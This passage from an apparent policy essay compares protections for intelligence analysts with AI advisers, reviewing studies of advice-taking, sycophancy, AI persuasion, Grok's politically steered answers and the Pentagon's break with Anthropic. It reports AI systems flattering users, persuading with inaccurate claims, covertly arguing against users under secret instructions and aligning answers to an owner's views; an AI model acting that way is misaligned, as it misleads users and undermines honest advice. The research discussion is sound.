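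After Egypt and Syria attacked Israel by surprise in October 1973, Israeli military intelligence set up a small review unit, nicknamed Ipcha Mistabra, Aramaic for roughly "on the contrary". Its officers write papers arguing against the prevailing assessment and can send them directly to the head of the service and to political leaders. Because disagreeing is their job, a manager cannot easily punish them for it.

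When a unit's job is to argue against assessments, a leader learns little from the mere fact that it objects. If one assessment in ten is wrong and the unit objects to all ten, each assessment still has a 10% chance of being wrong after the objection. The unit has to offer evidence or an argument that the leader can judge for herself. Israel still had such a unit on 7 October 2023, when Hamas's attack took the country by surprise.

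A leader can also misuse a rival view by commissioning it and showing people nothing else, much as Douglas Feith's staff did at the White House in 2002. Davis (2003) accepts in *Analytic Professionalism and the Policymaking Process* that officials may ask for devil's advocacy, even when they want an answer closer to their own view, as long as the analysts' preferred conclusion stays attached to the paper.

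### Fixed terms for intelligence chiefs

None of these arrangements protects the chief, who can dismantle most of them. In 2025 Betts suggested giving the DNI and the CIA director terms that would not end when the administration changes, like those of the FBI director and the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A chief who expects to outlast the president has less reason to please him and can still brief him every morning.

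A fixed term makes an early dismissal conspicuous but doesn't prevent it. Congress limited FBI directors to ten years in 1976 but left presidents free to dismiss them sooner. Bill Clinton dismissed one in 1993 and Donald Trump another in 2017. A third director, Christopher Wray, resigned before Trump returned to office in 2025 because Trump had made clear that he would replace him. That February, Trump also removed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff less than halfway through a four-year term.

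Congress could try to forbid dismissal without good cause, if the courts allowed it, but the president might then have to keep a chief he did not want to see. Betts also suggests choosing a chief from the opposing party, which has led to the same problem. President Kennedy chose John McCone, a Republican, to run the CIA. Lyndon Johnson kept McCone on but gradually stopped listening to him, and McCone resigned in 1965.

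In 2006, Pillar went further than Betts. He proposed modelling the intelligence agencies on the Federal Reserve, whose governors serve long fixed terms, and giving the agencies more freedom to speak to Congress and the public. Lamanna objects that the Federal Reserve makes policy, while intelligence agencies only advise on it. A central bank can raise interest rates whether or not the president reads its reports, but intelligence analysts with the same independence would still need him to read theirs.

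### Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee

In Britain policy officials help to write intelligence assessments, whereas in Washington only intelligence officers approve an estimate. The heads of the British intelligence agencies meet each week in the Joint Intelligence Committee, part of the Cabinet Office since 1957, with senior civil servants from the Foreign Office, the Home Office and other departments to agree assessments for the prime minister and Cabinet. Because the committee works by consensus, a policy department can in effect veto a text.

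Percy Cradock, who chaired Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee in the 1980s, said intelligence and policy belonged in "separate but adjoining rooms, with communicating doors and thin partition walls". The committee gives analysts constant access, and because they write its reports together, a minister can't easily single one of them out. But the authors include officials from departments with policies to defend. After Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, Lord Franks's inquiry recommended that the committee's chairman should no longer come from the Foreign Office.

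Americans would regard such a committee as a scandal. Lamanna thinks both countries are reacting sensibly to different conditions, whereas other scholars had attributed the difference to culture. In his view, politicization requires both an opportunity and an incentive. Closeness provides the opportunity, so a country can safely allow it only where leaders have little to gain by distorting an assessment. A field commander works right beside his intelligence officer but has no use for a false answer about where the enemy will attack. Contractors and members of Congress, however, have a strong reason to interfere with an assessment that will decide which weapon gets billions of dollars.

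Lamanna argues that British leaders have had weaker incentives for three reasons:

- **Secrecy.** A leader cannot use a secret paper to persuade people who aren't allowed to read it. When Lamanna asked David Omand, a former British intelligence coordinator, about Parliament's access to such reports, he replied, "That's none of their business." The CIA sent Congress some 5,000 reports in 1986 alone.
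- **Centralised power.** A British government normally controls the House of Commons, so it faces no rival branch looking for ammunition.
- **Size.** The committee had an assessments staff of perhaps 20 in the mid-1990s. People in so small a group can keep secrets more easily and notice when a colleague tailors the evidence.

Lamanna presents this as a theory that still needs testing. He compares two countries that differ in all three respects, so the comparison cannot show which respect matters.

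Britain's Iraq dossier is a better test, because the constitution and the size of the government hardly changed in the years before it. Secrecy did change when Tony Blair's government published the dossier in September 2002 and, for the first time, publicly cited the committee in support of a policy. Lamanna's theory predicts that this would put more pressure on the assessment, and there is some evidence that it did. Lord Hutton, a judge who investigated the death of a government weapons expert caught up in the dispute over the dossier, could not rule out that Blair's wish for a strong dossier had subconsciously influenced the committee's chairman, John Scarlett, and his colleagues. Lord Butler's review concluded that citing the committee had been a mistake.

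However, Blair gave up secrecy because he wanted to win support for a contested war. The war might have put pressure on the committee even if he had published nothing, although he would then have had less use for a stronger text. The committee had also wrongly judged in its confidential assessments that Iraq had weapons, and the more distant American analysts made the same mistake. The dossier therefore supports Lamanna's account of when officials overstate a judgement, but it gives no reason to think that closeness or distance made the judgement more accurate.

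Butler recommended that future chairmen of the Joint Intelligence Committee be senior enough to deal with ministers and clearly beyond their influence, which probably meant people in their last job. Scarlett did not fit that description, because the government had chosen him to run the Secret Intelligence Service (MI6) two months before Butler reported.

### Separating control from contact

Butler's proposal would preserve the chairman's access to ministers but remove what he might hope to gain from them. The better arrangements all work similarly. The leader discusses her questions, timetable and options with the adviser, but the adviser decides what to conclude, and someone other than the leader controls the adviser's career.

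Davis drew a line between questions and conclusions. Officials could ask for a second look, change the question, or reject the answer and get advice elsewhere. But they could not force analysts to change a judgement, misstate the confidence analysts had expressed, or attack analysts' competence in the press to protect a policy.

An imperfect separation can still be worthwhile. In the worked example of a leader with two possible advisers, the distant one added 6 percentage points to her accuracy and the close one added 9. If regular contact led her to heed the distant adviser half the time instead of a fifth, he would add 15 points. He would still add 10 points if the contact lowered his accuracy from 90% to 80%. If it fell below 78%, she would do better with the close adviser.

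Contact with an official might well reduce an analyst's independence. Lamanna describes how an analyst who likes an official may, unintentionally and without pressure, search harder for evidence that supports the official's view. Changing who sets the analyst's pay would not stop this. Even the Lyon workers whose prizes were assigned at random often moved towards their manager's opinion. Agencies can rotate briefers before friendships form, but each new briefer has to learn how the official thinks. Repeated requests for revision can also wear an analyst down. Davis warned analysts not to let such requests push a conclusion further than the evidence justified, but no rule can specify how many requests amount to an order.

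Formal protection has a different weakness, which is that someone has to enforce it. Davis's remedy for improper pressure was to tell the director of central intelligence, who would decide what to do. This does not help when the pressure comes from the director's own office. In 2025 Tulsi Gabbard's chief of staff, Joe Kent, pressed the acting chair of the National Intelligence Council to "rethink" the assessment on Venezuela, according to Curlee and Feinberg. The 2004 act was in force both then and when Pulte emptied much of the council a year later.

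An ombudsman who answered to Congress would be harder for a director to silence, but members of Congress have preferences too. In March 2011 James Clapper, then the director of national intelligence, testified that Muammar Gaddafi would probably defeat the rebels in Libya. Senators wanted the rebels to win, and at least one called for Clapper's resignation.

### Secrecy and exposure

Confidentiality protects candour because a leader can hear bad news without facing public criticism for it. But it may also leave the public misinformed. In 1960 President Eisenhower knew from spy planes and a satellite that the Soviet Union had no serious lead in missiles. He could not reveal his evidence, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the supposed "missile gap". Richard Nixon believed that he lost the election because of the issue.

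Robert Gates argued in 1987 that sharing intelligence with both parties in Congress was one of the surest guarantees of the CIA's independence, because each party could watch for a slant. Lamanna doubts that Congress would always recognise a slant, because the president's officials work much more closely with the analysts. Still, no one can expose suppression unless some outsider sees the papers.

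Delaying disclosure might give an adviser some protection and some access. In an invented example, a leader presses her analysts to slant an assessment whenever her gain would exceed her expected loss, which is the chance of exposure multiplied by 10. Under permanent secrecy, she gains only 1, but a 5% chance of exposure makes her expected loss 0.5, so she presses them. Immediate publication raises the chance of exposure to 50% and her expected loss to 5, but she now has a public to persuade and gains 6, so she still presses them. If the drafts stay secret for some years and then go to an independent reviewer, she again gains only 1, while a 30% chance of exposure makes her expected loss 3, so she does not press them. However, a leader who will be out of office by the time of the review may not care about exposure, and officials who expect a review may put less in writing.

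Confidential work has become public unpredictably. The public learned that Helms had deleted a passage on the SS-9 only when a Senate committee investigated years later. The council's Venezuela memo was published within a month, which may be why the council's leaders lost their jobs. The CIA ombudsman's 2026 survey remains unpublished. That privacy may have helped employees answer frankly, but it also keeps the public from knowing how many of them were worried.

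## Whether people keep listening to an AI that disagrees with them

An AI model can be available to its user at any hour, and it has no promotion to lose by giving an unwelcome answer. It therefore seems to offer the mix of access and protection that governments have struggled to give their analysts. But a user who dislikes the answers can stop asking for them. Experiments can reveal more about whether people keep listening than the official reviews of American intelligence could, because researchers can assign advice at random, record what people thought beforehand and measure how much they change their minds.

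### How far people move towards advice

The usual measure is the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from a first opinion towards the advice, as a fraction of the gap between them:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Suppose a manager guesses that a project will take 40 days, an adviser says 60, and she settles on 46. She moved 6 of the 20 days towards the adviser's estimate, so the weight she gave the advice is 0.3. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it fully. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* explains that a negative weight means she moved away from the advice. The weight is undefined when her first guess already matches the advice, so agreement isn't counted as influence.

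People usually move less than halfway from their own estimate toward an adviser's. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* pooled 129 datasets and found that people gave advice an average weight of 39%. Averaging two imperfect estimates tends to improve accuracy, so 50% would normally be a better rule. The best predictor of the weight people gave advice was what they knew about the adviser's quality.

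Early experiments also found that people give less weight to advice that is far from their own view. According to *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, this fits an old theory of attitude change in which people reject extreme opinions outright and so never reconsider their own. This can lead people to discount good advice when they most need it. In *How Expert Advice Influences Decision Making*, participants guessed apartment prices and then received advice that, unknown to them, was always the true price. They used it less when it was far from their guess.

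Later results were less consistent. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* cites one experiment in which distant advice got more weight and another in which distance made no difference. Advice that gets a lower weight can still change an estimate more. If the manager who guessed 40 gives a weight of 0.5 to advice of 50, she moves by 5. If she gives a weight of 0.2 to advice of 100, she moves by 12.

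### When an AI contradicts its user

Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, asked 377 Americans to look at photographs of faces and estimate the chance that each person was over 21. An on-screen AI then said whether the person was more likely over or under 21, and participants, who were paid for accuracy, could revise their estimates. Participants who were nearly sure barely changed their estimates when the AI agreed with them, but when it disagreed they changed them the most, more than participants who had been undecided.

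This looks like the reverse of the older finding, but people who are nearly sure the AI is wrong also have further to move. Someone who always moves a quarter of the way towards certainty that it is right would go from 5% to about 29%, but only from 50% to about 63%. The experiment does show that people did not dismiss an AI for contradicting a firm opinion, although few of them are likely to have had much pride at stake in guessing a stranger's age.

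People might care more about decisions involving money. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 400 South Korean employees with workplace pensions divided a hypothetical balance among 11 products. In spring 2024, each saw either an aggressive or a cautious portfolio produced by OpenAI's models and could then revise their own. The two groups' final portfolios differed by about 37% as much as the recommendations did. Four in five participants revised their choices, and nearly all of those moved closer to the AI's recommendation, closing about half the gap. A short explanation of the AI's reasoning made no detectable difference.

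The 37% is close to the average weight that people give to advice in general, though the measures are not identical. Choi and colleagues cite a finding by Balakrishnan and others that people give an algorithm's forecast only slightly more weight when it is more informative relative to their own. If so, an owner who pays for a more accurate AI may not listen to it much more.

Dietvorst and colleagues reported in 2015 that people relied less on algorithms than on human judgement, even when the algorithms did better. In 2018 they found that people would use an imperfect algorithm more if they could adjust its output, even slightly. Those experiments predate chatbots, and in some later ones people preferred an algorithm's advice to a person's. The Korean savers had complete control over their portfolios. Most of them used the advice, but only in part, so control may lead more people to use an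 AI's answer while limiting how much the answer changes what they do.

People's opinion of an AI is a poor guide to how much it changes their views. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026), 240 people ranked three drug-company shares, discussed them with an AI that argued for a ranking the researchers had chosen in advance, and ranked them again. People whose first ranking was further from the AI's moved further towards it, but judged its advice less correct. When the AI framed its arguments around a participant's circumstances and values, the proportion who reconsidered rose from 35% to 59%, with no detectable change in how they rated the AI.

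In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants found AI advisers more rational, trustworthy and convincing than human ones. Yet those advised by AI gave no more or less to charity than those who had human advice or none. When the researchers put the decision to the model directly, it gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times.

### Whether people prefer an AI that agrees with them

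Sycophancy is an AI model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. Developers train models partly on users' ratings, so if people rate agreement highly, training rewards the model for agreeing with them.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) compared the responses of 11 leading models with those of people. The models endorsed what users had done, or planned to do, 49% more often than people did. On average, they sided with the writer in 51% of 2,000 Reddit posts where forum members had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

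The paper also reports three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. Afterwards, those with the approving AI considered themselves more in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and were less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted the AI more, rated the quality of its responses about 9% higher, and rated their likelihood of using it again 13% higher. Across the experiments, people often described approving models as "objective" or "fair".

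These differences are modest, and they are between responses to an approving AI and a disapproving one. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral AI because people often took neutral replies as mild approval, so the experiments can't show whether flattery attracted people or criticism put them off.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people talked briefly to three unlabelled AIs, one that affirmed their views, one that stayed neutral and one that challenged them. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the affirming AI. These people tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than other participants to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging AI more often said that it was the most objective. Although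 a majority preferred the affirming AI, about 45% did not, even on personal matters, where people most want sympathy.

The same researchers followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Some used no AI, and the others had 12 conversations about personal problems with one of the three versions. Users of the affirming AI found it more helpful and intended more strongly to act on its advice. That is weak evidence of influence, because an AI that endorses a plan is advising people to do what they already meant to do. About 16% of AI users dropped out before the end, with no significant difference between the versions. But the researchers paid a bonus for completing every session, so the dropout rate is a poor measure of whether people would have come back to a challenging AI on their own.

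Shorter studies also find that people like a candid AI less but don't necessarily talk to it less. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants gave an "objective" AI an average trust rating of 3.73, compared with 4.26 for the ordinary version, which was already quite sycophantic. They exchanged slightly more messages with the objective AI (3.57 per discussion, compared with 3.38), though some of the extra messages may have been arguments.

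An AI that flatters its users can also lose their trust. Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, quote participants who trusted an AI less after it kept changing its position to match theirs. Several complained that it agreed with them without improving their arguments. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes experiments in which agreement reduced trust when the AI was also very friendly, because people found the combination insincere. Sun and Wang suggest that when the tone was neutral, users could mistake agreement for a genuine endorsement of their ideas. Kent expected analysts to lose credibility if they seemed to be campaigning, and an AI may lose it in a similar way if it seems to be trying to win its user's favour.

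### The two GPT-4o episodes

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Many users complained, and the company began withdrawing the update on 28 April. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it admitted having focused too much on short-term feedback, such as whether users gave an answer a thumbs-up.

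In August, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu. Many users now had the opposite complaint, that the new model was colder, and within days the company restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

These episodes don't clearly show whether users want flattery, even though users seemed to reject it in April and ask for it back in August. The model they wanted back in August was not the version that OpenAI had withdrawn in April. They may also have missed its style or familiarity, or resented losing it without warning. In both cases the people who complained were not a random sample, and nobody knows how many others were content. OpenAI had safety reasons as well as commercial ones to withdraw the April update, so its decision doesn't prove that customers were leaving.

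The April episode suggests how individual ratings can mislead a developer. A user may enjoy each flattering reply and still object once the pattern becomes obvious. If that happened, users might rate an AI that sometimes disagrees below a flattering one when comparing single answers, but prefer it after a month of use. Neither episode tests this, because neither involved a rival model that gave accurate but unwelcome advice.

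### Changing minds in a single conversation

Once a conversation is under way, an AI can be very persuasive, even with people who start out opposed. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader for about 15 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics and prepared for them. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI moved it by 4.6 points more. Across the first two experiments, 48% of people who had opposed a proposal supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the different groups of human persuaders.

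The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI's replies to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters they had coached. Under those limits, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37.

Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up. An AI with this much influence would improve a leader's decisions only if it was more accurate than she was, and she could not rely on her impression of the conversation to judge its accuracy.

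People who talked to the AI also gave Save the Children 21 pence more of a £1 bonus than a control group did, while those who talked to professional fundraisers gave 7 pence more. The AI was instructed to persuade people to donate, and much less money was at stake than in the experiment in which AI advice left donations unchanged, which may explain the different results.

When the researchers contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

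Researchers arrange conversations like these. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people choose their own subjects. They recruited 3,160 American voters to use a general-purpose chatbot for eight weeks. One group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's opinion of a universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation on the subject. The open conversation moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points in the intended direction. The eight weeks of covert argument moved it by 1 point, which is too small to distinguish from zero, although a more sensitive scale detected a slight shift.

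One reason was that the chatbot had few opportunities to bring up basic income. It did so in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw it mentioned. But even people who received a covert argument moved by only about 0.09 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.49 for the open conversation. A passing remark in a discussion of something else is probably too brief to change many minds. Timing also matters, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately. Among people whose conversations gave the chatbot an opening to raise the subject within a day of the final survey, the covert effect was about three times its average, but still less than a third of the open one.

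A leader who asks an AI whether her plan will work has raised the subject herself, so an honest AI adviser, unlike the covert chatbot, can disagree openly and at length. As long as she kept asking, her conversation would be more like the one that moved opinion by 21 points.

### Influence over many conversations

An argument can persuade people who find it unpleasant, but whether they come back for another conversation depends more on how the first one felt. Ibrahim and colleagues found that people chose the affirming AI because they felt understood, though its advice was no more useful. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, the chatbot that openly tried to persuade participants shifted their views, although they considered it far more biased than an ordinary chatbot. Even the covert version left people slightly less willing to keep using the chatbot. They sent about as many messages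 as everyone else, but the researchers were paying them to hold ten conversations a week.

Returning matters because influence adds up. In an invented example, a user has a choice of three AIs:

- A blunt AI corrects one of her mistakes in 40% of conversations, but each time there is only a 50% chance that she will come back. She has two conversations on average, and it corrects 0.8 mistakes.
- A tactful AI corrects a mistake in 20% of conversations, and there is a 90% chance that she will come back. She has ten conversations, and it corrects 2.
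- A flatterer corrects nothing, and there is a 95% chance that she will come back. She has 20 conversations and makes all the same mistakes.

The blunt AI would do as well as the tactful one if the chance of her coming back rose to 80%. Data on how often people actually return would settle which AI does better, but in most of the experiments people only said what they would do, or were paid to stay.

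Disagreement also need not be unpleasant. Hackenburg and colleagues found that people considered the fundraising AI more empathetic and enjoyable to talk to than the professionals, although it was pressing them for money. An AI may be able to change its manner without changing its conclusion, which is the kind of packaging Betts thinks analysts should be allowed. But as the Vietnam estimate shows, softening the wording can also weaken the judgement.

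### From ordinary users to leaders

Nearly all of these people were ordinary users or survey volunteers, and none was a president making decisions about a war, with a staff to consult and a public position to defend.

Leaders usually know more about their subject, which may make them harder to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about an issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. Rahman and colleagues found signs that less expert investors were easier to influence. Evidence from doctors, who are used to trusting their own judgement, is mixed. In one study of 15 family doctors, the experienced ones said they ignored an algorithm for assessing cancer risk when it conflicted with their own view, although the study didn't measure whether they did. In another, clinicians moved towards an algorithm's estimates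 even when they had strongly disagreed at first.

A leader's human advisers may also change their advice because of the AI. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) models an adviser who can predict what advice a client's AI would give her but not whether she will consult it. Suppose he thinks the right figure is 50, expects the AI to suggest 40 and knows that she would average his advice with the AI's. He can bring her to 50 by suggesting 60, but if she doesn't consult the AI, she may settle on 60. In a forecasting game with 69 people, a correction of this kind reduced the average error but didn't eliminate it, because players also gave weight to their own first guesses.

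Public commitment may be the largest difference. A pension saver who accepts half of an AI's advice doesn't have to explain that decision to anyone, but President Johnson could not have accepted half of the CIA's count of enemy troops in 1967 without undermining his claim that the war was going well. Another difference is that a participant who disliked a chatbot's answers could only argue or leave, whereas a model's owner can also have it retrained.

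## Whether an AI's owner would ignore, replace or retrain an insulated adviser

Suppose a developer built an AI adviser whose conclusions its owner could not change. Owners might simply stop using it. The worry rests on four premises:

1. Insulation stops the owner from changing what the AI concludes.
2. Owners value advisers partly for loyalty and agreeableness.
3. Another adviser is cheap to obtain.
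4. Nothing penalises an owner for switching.

If all four are true, an insulated adviser will lose its audience to one that the owner can steer. But the word "partly" allows for exceptions, because owners also want accurate advice. An owner will put up with a disagreeable AI if she values its accuracy more than the comfort of flattery. The argument is therefore weaker for owners who care more about accuracy.

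### Who can change an AI's answers

At least three parties can steer an AI, and protecting it from one does not stop the others. The user can argue with it or tell it what she hopes to hear. The organisation that buys it can write standing instructions, choose which documents it sees and sometimes train it further. The developer trains the underlying model and decides how far a customer's instructions can alter its behaviour. A government department could stop its minister from instructing an AI to be more optimistic, but the officials who control the instructions could still slant its advice. If the developer trained the AI to resist those officials, the developer would still be able to slant the advice.

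Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, was not insulated from its developer. In June 2025 a user of Musk's social network X asked Grok whether the American left or right had been more violent since 2016. Grok answered that right-wing violence had been more frequent and deadly. Musk called the answer a "major fail", accused Grok of parroting the legacy media and said he was working on it. On 4 July he announced that Grok had improved significantly. Two days later xAI published new instructions for Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated.

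For *How Elon Musk Is Remaking Grok in His Image* (2025), The New York Times put 41 political questions, written by a research group at the University of Chicago, to Grok under successive sets of instructions. By 11 July, Grok's answers had moved to the right on more than half the questions, especially those about government and the economy, and to the left on about a third, mostly about social issues. Musk's company could change Grok's answers within days, but it could not control the change precisely.

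On 8 July Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks, and xAI removed the instruction about political incorrectness. Musk said Grok had been "too eager to please" its users. On 12 July the company apologised and blamed a separate update, live for 16 hours, that had brought back old instructions, including one to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering. If this explanation is right, the worst answers came from an attempt to make Grok engaging and had little to do with Musk's complaint about the media.

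Grok 4, released on 9 July, came closer to soft politicization. When users asked for its opinion on a disputed subject, it sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering. xAI said that the model had no opinions of its own, so it looked for what xAI or Musk had said to align itself with the company. xAI then told Grok to rely on independent analysis and not on Musk's stated beliefs. By xAI's account, nobody had ordered the searches, so a rule against rewriting an AI's answers would not have prevented them.

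Musk could change Grok, so he had no need to replace it. An owner who couldn't change an AI would have to tolerate its unwelcome answers, ignore them or find another AI. This part of the argument seems right, provided nobody acting for the owner can change the AI either.

### When accuracy outweighs comfort

In the experiments on flattery, a small majority of people preferred an AI that affirmed their views, but they had little to lose from bad advice. An owner who loses money whenever her AI is wrong has a better reason to keep one that disagrees with her, but only if she can tell that it is more accurate.

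In an invented example, a candid AI is right 80% of the time, an agreeable one is right 70% of the time, and the two make their mistakes independently. If an insurer tries both on 100 claims and soon learns what each claim actually cost, the candid AI will have the better record about 94% of the time. If a head of government tries both on five major decisions, the candid AI will be ahead only 50% of the time, the two will tie 27% of the time, and the agreeable one will be ahead 23% of the time. Even if the head of government cares only about accuracy, she could easily pick the worse adviser.

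The example favors her by assuming that everyone agrees on who was right. Participants in the 1967 dispute over enemy numbers in Vietnam were still contesting it in court 17 years later. A leader can also blame a bad outcome on the people who carried out her plan, and she never sees what would have happened under the alternative plan.

Frequent feedback doesn't guarantee that customers will reward accuracy either. In *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), the forecaster Nate Silver reported that when the Weather Channel gave a 20% chance of rain, it rained only about 5% of the time. Anyone could check the forecasts the next day, but viewers mind getting caught in unexpected rain more than carrying an umbrella they don't need, so the channel had a commercial reason to exaggerate the chance of rain.

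An owner's preference for agreement should therefore matter least where bad decisions quickly and clearly lead to large losses that the owner bears. This is an inference, because nobody seems to have compared how long different kinds of owner keep a candid AI. If it is correct, insurers and trading firms would be the most willing to accept an insulated adviser, and presidents deciding on wars would be among the least willing.

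### The Pentagon's break with Anthropic

A person can switch to a rival chatbot in seconds, but a large organisation has more to undo. The US Defense Department found this when it broke with Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, in 2026. Their dispute was over how the department could use Claude, not over anything Claude had advised.

Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In autumn 2025 the defence department told Anthropic to remove its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told the company that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns.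 If it did not agree within three days, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use emergency powers to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, but gave the department and others six months to phase them out. Hegseth also announced that military contractors could not do business with Anthropic.

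The department argued that a supplier should not "insert itself into the chain of command" by restricting lawful uses, as Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reported. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, Thayer (2026) similarly argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company could decline the government's business, but that reserving control over a critical military tool created too much uncertainty. Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, feared that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an earlier operation.

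Amodei replied that the limits concerned broad areas of use, not operational decisions. He said Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do in surveillance. He also repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. The court later found it undisputed that Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model once the department had deployed it.

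The Pentagon found Claude hard to replace. Before the break, a defence official conceded that other companies' models were "just behind" for specialised government work, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). Pentagon staff told reporters in March that they considered Claude better than the alternatives, and some delayed replacing it, hoping for a settlement. Others went back to searching data by hand in Excel. One contractor's chief executive estimated that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months, according to Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026).

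The department left Anthropic anyway. Michael told reporters that about 90% of its classified work had moved to other models by 10 September, and that users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In October the technology chief of Palantir, a contractor whose software had relied on Claude, said that the replacement was complete and had not affected operations (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Both men had an interest in describing the transition as smooth. Two weeks later, Toh and Mullins (2026) wrote in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that it was still unclear whether the department had found an adequate substitute.

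Replacing the adviser was expensive, but the customer was determined enough to pay for it. The next change may cost less, because the department now plans to use several models. Michael called relying on a single one a mistake.

The courts have not penalised the department for switching. On 27 August the district court in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, but it accepted that the department could choose any supplier it liked. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, made under a different law (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would rehear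 the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

The penalties fell on the supplier, Anthropic. A senior official said in February that the department would make the company "pay a price", according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026). Karen Henderson, the dissenting appeals judge, warned that any replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same treatment, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Other developers could draw the same lesson as analysts could when Tulsi Gabbard dismissed the heads of the National Intelligence Council.

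This dispute still differed from one over advice. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" at the February meeting, and Anthropic said that its government customers had only ever praised the model's performance. Michael came closest to a complaint about Claude's judgement when he attacked its constitution, the document that sets out the values Anthropic trains it to hold. He objected to a "different policy preference that is baked into the model", according to Gizmodo's *The Pentagon Claims That Anthropic's Soul Creates a Supply Chain Risk*. In his memorandum justifying the designation, he also warned of hidden biases. But the department tests each new version before using it, and the court noted that the government had not explained in its record why testing would miss such biases.

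The department could not lawfully ignore the contractual restrictions it had agreed to, but a leader can ignore an unwelcome estimate at no expense. The owner of an insulated AI would therefore probably stop reading its unwelcome answers long before paying to replace it. This is an inference from that difference, but it fits how Nixon treated the CIA's daily brief.

### Contact without a career

An AI can read an owner's plans, timetable and assumptions in a file, and it doesn't need her to promote it. It may therefore be easier to keep an AI in contact with its owner but free of her control than it is with a human adviser. This could weaken the whole argument that independence reduces an adviser's influence.

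Claude's use at the Pentagon is a partial example of an insulated adviser. Claude worked with classified material, but the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's questions or change the deployed model. Anthropic therefore could not adjust Claude's answers to please a particular official. This protection applied only to each deployed version, because Anthropic trains each new one, and the appeals court observed that the Pentagon could not rely on AI systems that stayed "trapped in amber".

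An owner could start a fresh copy of an AI every morning and give it the same notes, without the delay that comes with a new human briefer. She could also have one copy assess her options with her preference in the file and another without it, which is impossible with a person who already knows her views. If their conclusions differed and nothing else in the file had changed, her preference would be the likely cause, although she would need to run several copies with each version of the file to rule out chance.

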